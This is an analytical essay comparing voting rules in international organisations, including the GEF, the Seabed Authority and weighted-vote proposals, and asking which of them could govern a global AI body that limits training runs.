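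### States and contributions in the Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund for environmental projects mainly in developing countries, uses a double majority based partly on financial contributions instead of population. Donors wanted a system like the World Bank's, where larger contributors have more votes, while developing countries wanted one like the UN's. Talks broke down in December 1993, and governments agreed on the double majority three months later.

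The GEF's council has 32 members, most of whom represent several countries. It tries to decide by consensus. If it holds a formal vote, a proposal needs the support of 60% of participating countries, and its supporters must have provided 60% of contributions. With 186 participants, at least 112 countries must support it. A few of the largest donors can block a proposal, and so can any 75 countries, however little they have paid. Unlike an IMF director, a GEF council member who represents several countries can cast each country's vote separately.

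The GEF is a good model for a fund that would buy computing power for poor countries, because neither donors nor recipients could control the spending alone. However, the GEF counts contributions since its start, so a government that paid generously in the 1990s keeps much of its voting weight after cutting its payments. A fund for chips, which go out of date quickly, should count only the past five years of contributions.

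The GEF's model is less suited to a limit on training runs. A donor outvoted at the GEF can give less next time, but a state outvoted on training runs would have to restrain its own companies.

### Interest groups in the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared this area and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind". The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which governments adopted in 1982 by 130 votes to 4, created the Authority to manage the area and its minerals on everyone's behalf.

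The United States voted against the convention, and several other industrial states abstained. The Authority was to have its own mining company, the Enterprise, which states would help to finance. Private miners would have to sell their technology to the Enterprise. The convention also limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land, and it let three-quarters of the members later change the mining rules for everyone. The Reagan administration refused to sign. It wanted, among other things, a voting system that reflected members' economic interests and financial contributions.

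By late 1993 sixty states had ratified the convention, enough for it to take effect a year later. Nearly all of them were developing countries. The Authority was about to open without the states that had the mining companies and would have paid most of its costs.

Governments therefore rewrote the deal before it took effect. An agreement of July 1994 removed the production limits and no longer required miners to hand over technology or states to finance the Enterprise. It also ended the power of a three-quarters majority of members to change the mining rules for the rest.

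The agreement also changed how the Authority's 36-member council votes. Its seats go to:

- four of the largest consumers or importers of the minerals
- four of the largest investors in seabed mining
- four major exporters of the minerals, at least two of them developing countries
- six developing countries with special interests, such as landlocked or island states
- 18 states that make the council geographically balanced

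Each group of four forms a "chamber", and the developing countries in the last two groups together form a fourth. Most important decisions need two-thirds of the council, and fail if a majority of any chamber votes against them. Forethought points out that a tie within a chamber isn't enough to block a decision, so a group of four needs three votes to do so when all its members attend. Three importing states can therefore stop something that the other 33 members want. The developing countries' chamber can also block decisions, but it needs many more votes to do so.

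The agreement's voting rule makes new restrictions hard to pass, but it also makes mining applications hard to refuse. Once the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the council must approve it unless two-thirds of its members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. If the council does nothing, the plan is normally approved after 60 days.

The agreement reserved a council seat for the United States, which had the largest economy in 1994, whenever it chose to join. Germany, Japan, France, Britain, Russia and China all joined within a few years. The Authority now has about 170 members, but the United States still isn't one of them.

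Forethought's suggestion that the United States stayed out because it couldn't get weighted voting is probably wrong, or at least incomplete. The chambers satisfied American negotiators, and the government signed the 1994 agreement the day after the General Assembly adopted it. Presidents of both parties later asked the Senate to approve it. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators who vote, and in 2012 opponents announced that they had 34 of the 100, just enough to block it.

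The United States' absence from the International Seabed Authority matters because the Authority can't bind a state that hasn't joined. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. That summer, after about a decade of drafting, the Authority's council still hadn't agreed on rules for commercial mining. The council can adopt those rules only by consensus, so voting by chambers doesn't help.

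For AI, the most useful idea here is to give a veto to groups with a common interest instead of to named states. One chamber of an AI council could hold the four states with the most computing power, and another could hold states that mainly use foreign models. Under the Authority's rule, the United States and China couldn't block a limit on training runs if the other two states in their chamber supported it, because a tied vote doesn't block a decision. Founders who wanted to reassure the frontier states could treat a tie as a block.

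No seabed mining industry existed when governments wrote these rules, so the minerals mostly stayed on the seabed while governments argued. AI companies would keep training models through any similar delay, which is an important limit to the comparison.

### Hudson's Binding Triad

Richard Hudson, an American journalist who had reported on the UN for twenty years, wanted the General Assembly to pass binding law. To make that acceptable, he proposed a triple majority called the Binding Triad, under which a resolution would bind every state if it won enough support by number of states, population and contributions to the UN budget.

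Accounts of the plan differ on how large the three majorities must be. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) describes a simple majority on each count. *Binding Triad, Anyone?* (Silva, 1990), a review of Hudson's own film about the plan, gives the threshold as two-thirds on all three, as does *Revitalizing the United Nations* (Schwartzberg, 2004), which cites Hudson's 1981 publication. The difference matters because the United States and China together pay 42% of the UN budget, so they could jointly block a resolution that needed two-thirds of contributions but not one that needed a simple majority.

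Hudson's *Binding Triad* presents the plan as a way to make it possible for countries to disarm. The Assembly would become the top level of a global federation, to which people would delegate some of their sovereignty as they already do to cities and national governments. According to Silva, the UN would have no armed forces of its own and would never decide a country's internal affairs. The World Court would settle doubtful cases.

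The second limit would be hard to apply to AI. An American company that trains a model in Texas is acting inside the United States, but the model may affect people everywhere. Under Hudson's plan, the World Court might have to decide whether a training run was an internal affair before anyone could enforce a restriction on it. An AI treaty should settle that question in its text.

Hudson tried out the system at three weekend sessions with diplomats from UN member states. The sessions may have shown that people could operate it, but diplomats give up nothing when they lose in a mock session.

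Supporters expect a triple majority to make resolutions more legitimate, and The Foreign Service Journal adds that it would encourage governments to pay their dues. When American senators withheld money from the UN in the 1990s, the United States kept the same vote in the Assembly, but it would have lost influence under Hudson's rule.

Schwartzberg's main objection is that the Triad leaves very small states with too much power. Just over a third of the members could block a resolution even if they had less than 1% of the world's people and paid almost none of the budget.

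### Schwartzberg's average

Schwartzberg, an American geographer, preferred to average the same three measures:

weight = (P + C + M) / 3

P is a state's share of the population of all UN members, C is its share of the contributions paid to the regular UN budget, and M is its share of the membership, which is 1/193 or 0.518% for every state. The table uses UN population projections for 2025 and the budget shares that the UN set for 2025 to 2027, and assumes that every state pays in full. The last column gives Schwartzberg's own results from 2003 data.

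| | Population | UN budget | Membership | Weight now | Weight in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.8% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| China | 17.2% | 20.0% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| United States | 4.2% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| Nigeria | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Germany | 1.0% | 5.7% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Tuvalu | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.17% | 0.17% |

China now has a larger voting weight than the United States because its share of the UN budget has risen from 1.5% to 20%. Part of that rise had already happened when Citizens for Global Solutions, an American group that campaigns for a stronger UN, recalculated the weights and got 9.6% for China and 9.0% for the United States. The weights changed without renegotiation, which is a clear advantage over the IMF. But if the United States had accepted the formula in 2003, when it would have had the most votes,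 it would now be in second place.

In World Federalist Movement – Canada's *Binding UNGA Decisions without Charter Amendment* (2017), Schwartzberg expects populous poor states to like P, large economies to like C and small states to like M. This fairly describes a bargain but doesn't explain why each term should count for exactly a third. Schwartzberg treats the equal shares as a starting point. After about fifteen years, the Assembly could move to (2P + 2C + M)/5, and perhaps later to (3P + 2C + M)/6. On current figures, the last formula would give China a weight of 15.4%, the United States 9.5% and India 9.4%, and would halve Tuvalu's weight.

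Small states would lose much of their voting weight from the start. In 2003, 158 of the 191 members would have had less weight than under equal votes, and their combined share would have fallen from 83% to 38%. Schwartzberg argues that 38% of the votes in an Assembly with real power is worth more than 83% in one that others can ignore. This depends on those states voting together. Under today's weights, the fifty or so states with the most weight could reach two-thirds together, and the other 140 or so could not block them.

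Schwartzberg adds one separate majority requirement, based on population. A binding decision would need two-thirds of the weighted votes, and the states casting those votes would together have to contain more than half of the population of all the states voting. The decision would also have to concern a subject on an agreed list. The population requirement protects people in large countries but not small states.

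The 2017 plan gives them much more. Schwartzberg had come to think that amending the UN Charter was too difficult, so the plan keeps the requirement for two-thirds of the states and adds a weighted formula and a requirement for at least half of the world's people. Any 65 states could again block a resolution, which was the main objection to Hudson's plan. The Assembly also probably could not make its own resolutions binding without an amendment, because the Charter mostly limits it to recommendations. A new AI treaty would avoid this problem because its founders could give its organs whatever powers they agreed on.

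Counting only paid contributions could substantially reduce the United States' voting weight. Peace Magazine's *A Bold Campaign to Confront Global Crisies* puts the American debt to the UN at $1.5 billion in October 2025, nearly two years of its regular budget dues, compared with $192 million for China. If the United States paid only half of what it owed over the counting period and every other country paid in full, its weight would fall from 8.9% to 5.7%. Schwartzberg meant the formula to reward prompt payment, but Congress could reduce the country's votes on AI safety by withholding dues over an unrelated dispute.

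Schwartzberg suggests that specialised agencies use measures from their own fields, such as food production for the UN's food agency. If an AI body used computing power instead of contributions in the average, the United States would have about 27% of the votes and China 11%. The United States would have by far the most votes but would still need allies to block a two-thirds decision. The main attraction of averaging for AI is that it avoids the veto the United States would have if decisions needed a separate two-thirds majority of computing power.

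### Who could block a limit on training runs

Suppose an AI body adopts Hudson's original rule and votes on a limit on large training runs. The limit needs two-thirds on each count.

| Count | Needed to pass | Small groups that could block |
|---|---|---|
| States | 129 of 193 | Any 65 states |
| Population | Two-thirds | India and China |
| Contributions to the UN budget | Two-thirds | The United States and China, or the United States, Japan and Germany |

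Neither frontier state could block the limit alone. The United States pays 22% of the budget and would need allies that pay about another 11%. With Japan and Germany, it could block a limit that the other 190 states supported, although the three have less than 7% of the world's people. China could block the limit with help from either India or the United States.

If each count required only a simple majority, all these groups would be too small to block a decision. The United States and China would need Japan and at least one more country to reach half of the contributions, and India and China would need several other populous states to reach half of the population. A group of 65 states would need 32 more.

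The choice of third measure affects the result more than the choice of threshold. If the founders replaced contributions with computing power, the United States could block the limit by itself under either threshold, but China, the other frontier state, could not.

These blocking groups form only if their members agree. India and China would have to want the same thing, and Germany would have to side with an American government against most of the EU. But supporters of the limit have to win on all three counts, so a state that opposes it needs to block only one and can look for allies on whichever is easiest.

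### Does every added majority favour inaction?

The general objection to combined rules is that each extra test can only block proposals that would otherwise pass. When the status quo is dangerous, this favours whoever benefits from keeping it. A double majority protects a small state from a bad rule, but not from a disaster that an AI system causes because no rule passed.

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, think all existing voting systems are unsatisfactory, less because of great-power politics than because it is difficult to combine efficient decisions with protection for members. They propose quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on a question costs more than the last, so that two votes cost four times as much as one and three cost nine times as much. A state could save its votes for the questions it cared about most, but Posner and Sykes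 admit that the system may be too new or unusual for governments to adopt.

An extra majority requirement makes proposals harder to pass, and how much harder depends on its threshold. In the five-member example, 14 of the 32 possible combinations of supporters can pass a proposal when only population counts. Also requiring the support of three members rules out only one of these, the two giants on their own. Raising the population threshold from 51% to 65% rules out six more. Founders worried about deadlock could therefore keep several majorities and lower the percentages, although the extra majorities would block more proposals in a body whose large and small members usually disagreed.

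Thresholds can also differ by type of decision. Many organisations already do this, and Forethought finds that the strictest rules usually apply to money, security and changes to the founding treaty. An AI body could use something like the following:

| Decision | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Pause one AI system for 30 days after a serious incident | More than half of the council |
| Update testing methods | More than half of the states, with more than half of the population |
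| Spend the common fund | 60% of states and 60% of contributions, as at the GEF |
| Adopt a lasting limit on training runs | Three separate majorities |
| Change the voting rules | Three separate two-thirds majorities |

The emergency rule has to be easy to use, because a dangerous system could do its damage before 193 governments finished a vote weighted by population. It also has to be hard to abuse, or a council majority that disliked American companies could declare one emergency after another. The treaty could require the body's technical staff to confirm that an incident had happened, and allow only one pause for each incident unless the members renewed it under the stricter rule.

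A second organ can also step in when the first is deadlocked. In 1950, after Soviet vetoes had kept the Security Council from acting, the General Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) explain in *The General Assembly* that the resolution lets the Assembly take up a threat to peace and recommend collective action when the permanent members can't agree. The plenary of an AI body could have the same right when its council can't agree on how to respond to an incident. The plenary could only recommend a pause, but a government that ignored the recommendation would have to do so publicly.

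The hardest choice is whether the pause should end or continue after day 30. If it ends unless three majorities extend it, a frontier state with a few allies can wait for it to run out. The treaty could instead continue the pause until three majorities agreed to lift it. The World Trade Organization uses a similar reversed rule for trade disputes, where a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. For AI, a reversed rule would let a small group keep a company's system switched off indefinitely. A compromise would extend the pause automatically once, for long enough to inspect the system, and require the three majorities for anything longer.

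## Which allocation states would accept and obey

A global AI body's votes matter only if states join it and carry out even the decisions they voted against. Supporters of equal or population-based voting expect a fair share of votes to bring in governments that had no part in earlier AI rules. Those who favour weighted votes expect equal or population-based voting to keep out the United States and China, whose absence would do most to defeat a limit on training runs. Both groups could be right, and founders would then have to decide which states' absence to accept.

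### Two costs of a voting rule

Posner and Sykes, the legal scholars who proposed quadratic voting in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, also have a theory of which voting rule states will choose. As Forethought summarises it, states weigh the time and effort of getting enough governments to agree (decision costs) against what they lose when others outvote them (exploitation costs). A higher voting threshold raises decision costs and lowers exploitation costs.

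Reaching a decision becomes much harder when many governments must each consent, even if every government would independently accept 99%, or 95%, of proposals.

| States that must all consent | Chance of passing if each accepts 99% | Chance of passing if each accepts 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 90% |
| 25 | 78% | 28% |
| 166 (the World Trade Organization) | 19% | 0.02% |
| 193 (the United Nations) | 14% | 0.005% |

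Real governments bargain and copy one another, so unanimity works better than this, but large bodies do find it much harder than small ones.

Posner and Sykes predict that states with similar interests will accept lower voting thresholds, because being outvoted harms them less. They expect the same of patient states, which can hope to win later what they lose now. Since they think rich states are usually more patient, they expect organisations of rich states to have lower thresholds than organisations of rich and poor states.

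An AI body with two frontier states and 191 others would be about as mixed as an organisation can be. The theory therefore predicts a strict voting rule, but strict rules make decisions hardest to reach in a body of that size. Founders could reduce this difficulty by requiring consent only from the states with the most to lose. Vetoes for the United States and China would protect both, and decisions would be far easier to reach than with 193 vetoes. The other members would face a different risk of exploitation, because either frontier state could block rules that protect them.

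The assumption about patience also fits AI badly. The United States is rich, but a government that fears its rival will overtake it within a year may value next year's cooperation very little. And if an AI disaster happens because no rule passed, slow decisions will have done much more harm than taking up diplomats' time.

### Would an outvoted state comply?

Nobody can force a powerful government to obey a vote. Maggi and Morelli (2003) modeled this problem in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*. In their model, an organization's members vote on a series of proposals, each of which works only if everyone takes part. A member that loses a vote compares what it would gain by refusing to comply with what it would lose if cooperation then broke down.

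In a hypothetical example, three states vote by simple majority, and each is equally likely to be for or against any proposal. When a proposal passes, each supporter gains 5 and each opponent loses 3. One time in eight, all three are in favour, for a combined gain of 15. Three times in eight, only two are in favour, for a combined gain of 7 across the three states. On average, a state can expect to gain 1.5 from each proposal, compared with about 0.6 if proposals needed unanimous support.

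All three states should therefore prefer majority voting before they know which side they will be on. An outvoted state avoids a loss of 3 by refusing to comply, but if this ends the cooperation, it loses 1.5 on every later proposal. It gains by complying only if it expects more than two further proposals and values them as much as the present one. If it stood to lose 30 from a single decision, it would have to expect more than twenty further proposals.

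Maggi and Morelli conclude that members can sustain majority voting if they value the future, make decisions together often and tend to agree. Otherwise, unanimity is the best rule that members will obey, even though they would all expect to do better under an enforced majority rule. Under some conditions the best arrangement is unanimity when the stakes are high and majority voting when they are low, which is roughly how the EU divides its decisions. Compensating the states that lose a vote makes majority voting easier to sustain, but not always possible.

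These results assume that members can't tell in advance which side they will be on, but the United States and China can, at least when the subject is their own training runs. In the example, a state that always opposed what the other two wanted would lose 0.75 per proposal on average, so the prospect of more votes would give it no reason to comply. It would need some other benefit from membership, most obviously its rival's restraint. An American government might keep to a limit because breaking it would release China from the same limit, and the votes of the other 191 members would have little effect on that decision.

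States can also protect themselves by leaving. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that the right to leave is more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where they decide unanimously. They see it as insurance for weak states, which might otherwise fear that stronger members would change policy later. Their statistics are consistent with that explanation but can't prove that a right to leave persuaded any state to join.

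In an AI body, the right to leave would help strong states more than weak ones. A small state that left would lose access to shared computing power, while a frontier state that left could start a training run the body had forbidden. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 after giving a year's notice, using a right to withdraw that it had reserved when it joined in 1948. An AI treaty would need a notice period longer than it takes to prepare and finish a large training run, with limits and inspections in force until that period ends.

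### What the founders of other organisations chose

In *Balancing design objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) recorded the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 45% chose majority voting with equal votes, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. Small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to choose unanimity. Weighted voting became noticeably rarer among new organisations after the late 1970s. Whether the founders were democracies made no significant difference.

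A body that limited training runs would deal with a similar subject to a security organisation but have more members. Half of all the organisations started with fewer than ten members, which makes unanimity fairly easy to reach. Blake and Payton mention one of these, the International Bauxite Association, which countries that produced aluminium ore set up in the 1970s. Australia, the only developed country among the founders, objected to majority voting because the developing countries could outvote it. The others agreed to unanimity so that Australia would join. An AI body would similarly need the United States and China, but giving all 193 members a veto would halt most of its work.

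The dataset shows which rules founders settled on, but not how many states a different rule would have attracted. It excludes failed negotiations, which left no organisation to count. Blake and Payton also had to leave out 68 organisations whose rules they couldn't find, and they recorded only the rule for ordinary decisions in each organisation's highest organ. An organisation can therefore count as majoritarian even if its budget or treaty amendments require unanimity. The 45% figure still shows that governments often accept equal votes and majority decisions, though many of those decisions require little of the outvoted states.

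Blake and Payton argue that no voting rule achieves everything founders want. Unanimity is slow, but it makes joining safe and compliance likely because states have already agreed to whatever passes. Majority voting is quicker but more likely to drive away states that expect to lose. Weighted votes help attract powerful states but give weak states less reason to obey.

The last of these trade-offs depends on the AI body's task. Nothing would happen if Tuvalu ignored a limit on training runs, so for that task poor compliance by small states would be acceptable if it meant including both frontier states. Poor compliance would matter more for incident reporting, which depends on regulators in nearly every country. The difference will shrink as more states acquire enough computing power to train dangerous models.

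### What officials and the public think

In *Who performs better?*, Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) asked about a thousand delegates to assess 49 international organisations. According to Forethought, delegates thought organisations that decided by consensus were worse at solving problems, and they gave better ratings to organisations whose staff had more independence. They also considered regional organisations, and those open to companies and civil society, more legitimate. But members may choose consensus because they disagree about hard problems, so the low ratings may reflect the difficulty of the problems more than the consensus rule.

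An experiment avoids this difficulty by assigning the rule at random. Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024), in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, asked officials from 35 organisations to read a description of an imaginary one and judge how far its members would comply. Four features varied at random:

- whether all members could take part in decisions or a few powerful states dominated them
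- whether the organisation could impose economic sanctions or only name and shame
- whether it could inspect or had to rely on states' own reports
- whether outside experts helped to produce its evidence

Open decision-making raised expected compliance by about 0.15 on a scale from −2 to +2, and economic sanctions raised it by 0.17. Inspections and outside experts made no clear difference. This modestly supports the idea that states obey bodies that give them a say. But the effect of open decision-making is less than 4% of the scale's length, and it concerns a chance to take part, which weighted voting could also provide.

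The 978 answers came from a survey with a response rate of only 8.4%. They show what officials expect of states in general, but the success of a limit on training runs would depend on two states in particular. A powerful state might comply more readily with a body it dominates, but the experiment did not cover that possibility.

Experiments with the public have produced conflicting results. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority*, described possible climate agreements to 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. Replacing consensus with majority voting did not significantly change how legitimate people found the arrangement on average, although they understood that it meant less national control. People interested in international politics considered arrangements with more authority more legitimate.

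In *Developing-Country Representation and Public Attitudes toward International Organizations*, McDowell, Steinberg and colleagues (2024) varied who held the power instead. People in Argentina, China, South Africa and Turkey were more willing for their country to take part in the IMF if developing countries had more weight there, mainly because they considered the procedure fairer. The two experiments suggest that people care less about the threshold than about whose votes count for more, although the experiments also differed in subject and country.

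Fairness and self-interest are hard to separate in survey answers about international organisations. *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, a six-country experiment by Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, found wide support for keeping or increasing the UN's authority, but people's opinions on particular reforms depended partly on whether their own country would gain influence. However, Brutger's *At What Cost?* found that liberals in the United States disliked American dominance of international organisations because it seemed unfair.

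Results also matter to the public. Dellmuth and Tallberg gave people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States information about seven organisations, and found that information about both performance and procedure changed their views of legitimacy. An AI body with fair votes could still lose public trust if it failed to prevent a disaster.

None of these experiments concerned AI, and citizens don't ratify treaties. The results suggest that an American president who accepted majority voting might not automatically face a public backlash, but they are little evidence of whether a president would want to accept it.

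### The vote of 117 to 2

The best direct evidence on AI comes from the General Assembly's decision on 12 February 2026 to appoint the UN's scientific panel. The Assembly might have made the appointments without a vote, but the United States asked for one. Members voted 117 to two in favour, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 members, more than a third of the Assembly, cast no recorded vote.

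According to the United Nations, the American representative objected to the panel "with sovereignty in mind". She called both the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

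Hardly any government publicly agreed with her. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU and fifteen other states, including Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway and South Korea. Ukraine, also one of the fifteen, had abstained only because of the Russian expert.

The four states that withheld support came from every UN regional group except Asia-Pacific, counting the United States as Western, so the vote did not set one region against another. Two of them, Paraguay and Tunisia, belong to the Group of 77, so that coalition did not vote as one either. The regional pattern cannot be described more exactly without knowing why 72 states were missing. Some may have had no delegate free that day.

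In 2024 the Assembly adopted one AI resolution drafted by the United States and another drafted by China, both without a vote, so there is no record of who supported them. In December 2024 a resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 166 votes to three, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. In both recorded votes the opposition was small and came from different governments each time. This gives little support to the fear that the Global South would regularly outvote the West on AI, but none of these resolutions required states to limit anything, and a vote on a binding rule could divide them very differently.

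### Does the United States object to its share or to the authority?

Founders could offer the United States a larger share of the votes if it objects to having one vote in 193, but that would not help if it objects to any international authority over AI.

The panel is a good test because it has so little authority. Its experts don't vote on behalf of governments, its reports don't bind states, and two of its 40 members are American. Changing the vote weights would not have made it less of a threat to American companies. The speech contained no complaint about vote shares. Its closest objection was to the panel "as currently constituted", so the United States might accept a different panel, perhaps outside the UN.

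The American record also suggests that a state's voting power doesn't settle whether it will accept a body. The United States had one vote in the Assembly both in 2024, when it sponsored a UN resolution on AI, and in 2026, when it opposed the panel, but the administration had changed in between. In an older example, governments rewrote the Seabed Authority's voting rules to suit American negotiators, and the United States still hasn't joined.

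The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security adds a little evidence. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported that month in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Neither the United States nor China signed, and vote weights can't explain their absence because the Paris Call has no votes. However, almost no other states signed either, and a government may stay out of a French initiative for reasons unrelated to authority.

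This evidence fits a general objection to international authority better than a complaint about vote shares. As wider background, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes how support for multilateral cooperation has weakened in rich countries as global trade has produced losers there. But the objection may not be permanent. The United States accepts that the IMF and the UN Security Council can make consequential decisions, and it can veto the most important ones in both. If a future administration wanted a limit on China's training runs and accepted that the United States would be bound too, it would probably ask for a veto again. Vote shares would then help settle the terms on which the United States joined, although they could not have made it want to join.

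China's position is harder to test. At the February meeting it asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". It has accepted an equal vote at WAICO, but WAICO sets no limits on Chinese developers, so China may not support equal votes in a body that can limit training runs.

Past experience suggests that a veto for the two frontier states mostly would not drive the others away, provided that members received something valuable. About 190 states belong to the IMF although the United States can block changes to its quotas. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a development bank in Beijing, attracted about a hundred members although China has about 26% of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions, which need 75%. Forethought points out that Britain joined with around 3% of the votes and the Netherlands with around 1%.

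Those two organisations lend money, which makes unequal votes easier to accept. The nearest equivalent for an AI body would be access to chips, models and testing laboratories. Small states would also have to trust the powerful members to share these fairly. Druschke (2026), in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, found evidence that large economies can steer resources towards partners they prefer when voting power depends on financial contributions, but found no sign of this at the UN. The frontier states' veto should therefore cover limits on their own developers but not decisions about which countries receive help.

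### Do votes matter if nobody votes?

Lockwood Payton (2010) notes that almost all international organisations have official voting rules but often decide without using them. A diplomat might say that attention to votes is therefore misplaced, because most of these organisations reach decisions by consensus. If the diplomat is right, founders could give everyone whatever votes they asked for and rely on negotiation.

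Voting shares matter even in bodies that usually decide by consensus. The IMF's executive board rarely takes a formal vote, but Blake and Payton cite research showing that a consensus there means that directors with enough votes to pass a proposal already support it. Opponents have little reason to insist on a vote they would lose. The Inter-American Development Bank also makes most decisions by consensus, yet its staff have withdrawn loan proposals that would not have had the votes to pass. Governments would probably not have spent so many years arguing over IMF quotas if the votes attached to them made no difference.

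The AIIB also seeks consensus among members who know that a weighted vote could follow. China can negotiate knowing that no major change will pass without it. *Remodel the World Trade Organization* (Gu, 2025) compares the AIIB with the World Bank, where 25 directors meet regularly and decide for all the members. The AIIB's directors don't live in Beijing, and they leave more of the work to the bank's president and managers. A member with 1% of the votes may therefore depend more on the staff's judgement than on its own vote.

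Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have equal votes but rarely use them. The rules allow a majority vote when consensus fails, but in practice any of the 166 members can hold up a new agreement. Gu argues that the problem is requiring consensus among the entire membership, since the World Bank and the AIIB use consensus successfully but need it only among one or two dozen people. Gu proposes a board of about 20 that members would elect with the help of a formula based on trade, budget contributions and other measures.

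The table of consents above supports Gu's point about size. If each participant accepts 99% of proposals, a group of 25 can still agree on most of them, but a group of 166 can agree on few. But a small board also takes decisions away from the states not on it, and WTO members would have to agree by consensus to create one. Gould (2016) quotes a warning that giving up consensus could make the WTO more efficient but less legitimate. A board could raise the same worry among states that lost their direct say.

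A single member can block appointments to the WTO's appeals body. The United States did so after coming to believe that WTO judges were making law through rulings that a losing state can't block. The appeals body has been unable to hear cases since the end of 2019. An AI tribunal would be open to the same tactic unless its judges stayed in office until members appointed their successors, or a majority of members could appoint them.

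States also trade their formal votes. Eldar's *Vote-Trading in International Institutions* describes deals in which states exchange support on subjects such as trade, the use of force and the election of judges, often between a rich country and a poor one. States would not make these deals if votes had no effect. But vote-trading weakens the protection that equal votes give small states, because a government that needs money may trade its vote on AI safety for help with something more urgent. A secret ballot would make such deals harder to enforce, but it would also prevent citizens from seeing how their government voted.

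Forethought cites a 1980 article in which the legal scholar Stephen Zamora claimed that organisations with weighted votes reach consensus most often. He attributed this to their narrow tasks, objective criteria for decisions and capable staff. A fund that buys chips for poor countries could have all of these. A body that decides when a model is too dangerous to train would struggle to find objective criteria, so some of its disagreements would probably end in a vote.

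### A few states first, or everyone from the start?

Founders could begin with a few states and admit others later, or open the body to all 193 UN members at once. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, began in 1947 with 23 members. According to Forethought, Western powers accepted equal votes in it because it was mostly a place to negotiate and they could easily withdraw. A plan from the same period for a larger trade organisation never took effect.

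Maggi and Morelli's model gives some support to starting small. In the model, an organisation whose members can decide whom to admit may begin with unanimity and move to majority voting later, but never the reverse. The International Organization for Standardization and the EU both made this change. The model also predicts that organisations with unanimity will usually be smaller. A small AI body could therefore start by requiring every founder to agree, and relax that rule once members trusted one another. But a founder that benefits from its veto may refuse to give it up, as the United States can at the IMF.

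Chesterman discusses a related suggestion by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas that small groups of like-minded states could settle norms that later become the basis for wider cooperation. Chesterman replies that this takes time the rest of the world may not have. The approach is also weak for AI because the United States and China are not like-minded. The Paris Call brought together governments that could agree quickly, but not those whose restraint matters most.

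A limit on training runs could begin with just the two frontier states, the United States and China. They would have no argument about vote weights until a third state applied, because a simple majority of two members requires both. Under a simple majority with equal votes, the newcomer would decide every question on which the first two disagreed. China would be unlikely to admit Britain on those terms, and the United States would be unlikely to admit Russia.

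The two frontier states could solve this by requiring that any change to the limit have the consent of both, plus a majority of all members. New members could then block a change but not impose one, so neither frontier state would have to fear being outvoted by the other's allies. Later members would have more influence than if they stayed out, but a limit that turned out to be too weak would be hard to tighten.

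The body's rules would not bind countries outside it, so a developer might move to one of them. The two frontier states could discourage this for a while by refusing to supply chips to states that hosted such developers. This pressure would weaken as other countries learned to make advanced chips, or as developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips. A small body would then need many more members, and it might have to offer them better terms.

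Founders can also pressure states into joining an organisation. When some members resisted the commitments that came with the WTO, the largest economies left the old trade agreement and signed a new treaty. Any state that wanted to keep its trading rights with them had to sign too, and Forethought reports complaints that this was coercive. The two frontier states could apply similar pressure by giving only members access to their best models. Most states would probably join, but governments that joined under pressure might report incidents late or inspect their data centres carelessly.

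Universal membership from the start avoids this resentment. Frontier states would give up little by accepting it for scientific assessments and voluntary standards, since these bind nobody. But membership alone would not make every government active. Natorski observes that only a few states take part continuously in the most important AI initiatives, and the 72 missing votes in February suggest that many would struggle to attend another body's meetings. A universal body would need to pay for delegates and technical advice from its first year.

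These approaches can exist side by side. All UN members could join a body for assessment, standards and shared computing power, while a smaller group that included both frontier states agreed on limits to training runs. The wider body's members would want some influence over the smaller one. They could send observers to its meetings, receive its inspection reports, and require it to reconsider a limit within a fixed time. If the frontier states refused even these rights, the other members could make their cooperation conditional on them, for example when American or Chinese companies wanted to build data centres in their territory.

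Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions usually follow crises, as the League of Nations followed the First World War and the UN the Second. A serious AI incident could change the American position faster than any offer of votes. It would leave little time to negotiate, which would give an advantage to the states already involved in the talks. States that want to join later should therefore get the terms of entry written into the founding treaty, including a date on which the founders' vetoes lapse unless the wider membership renews them.
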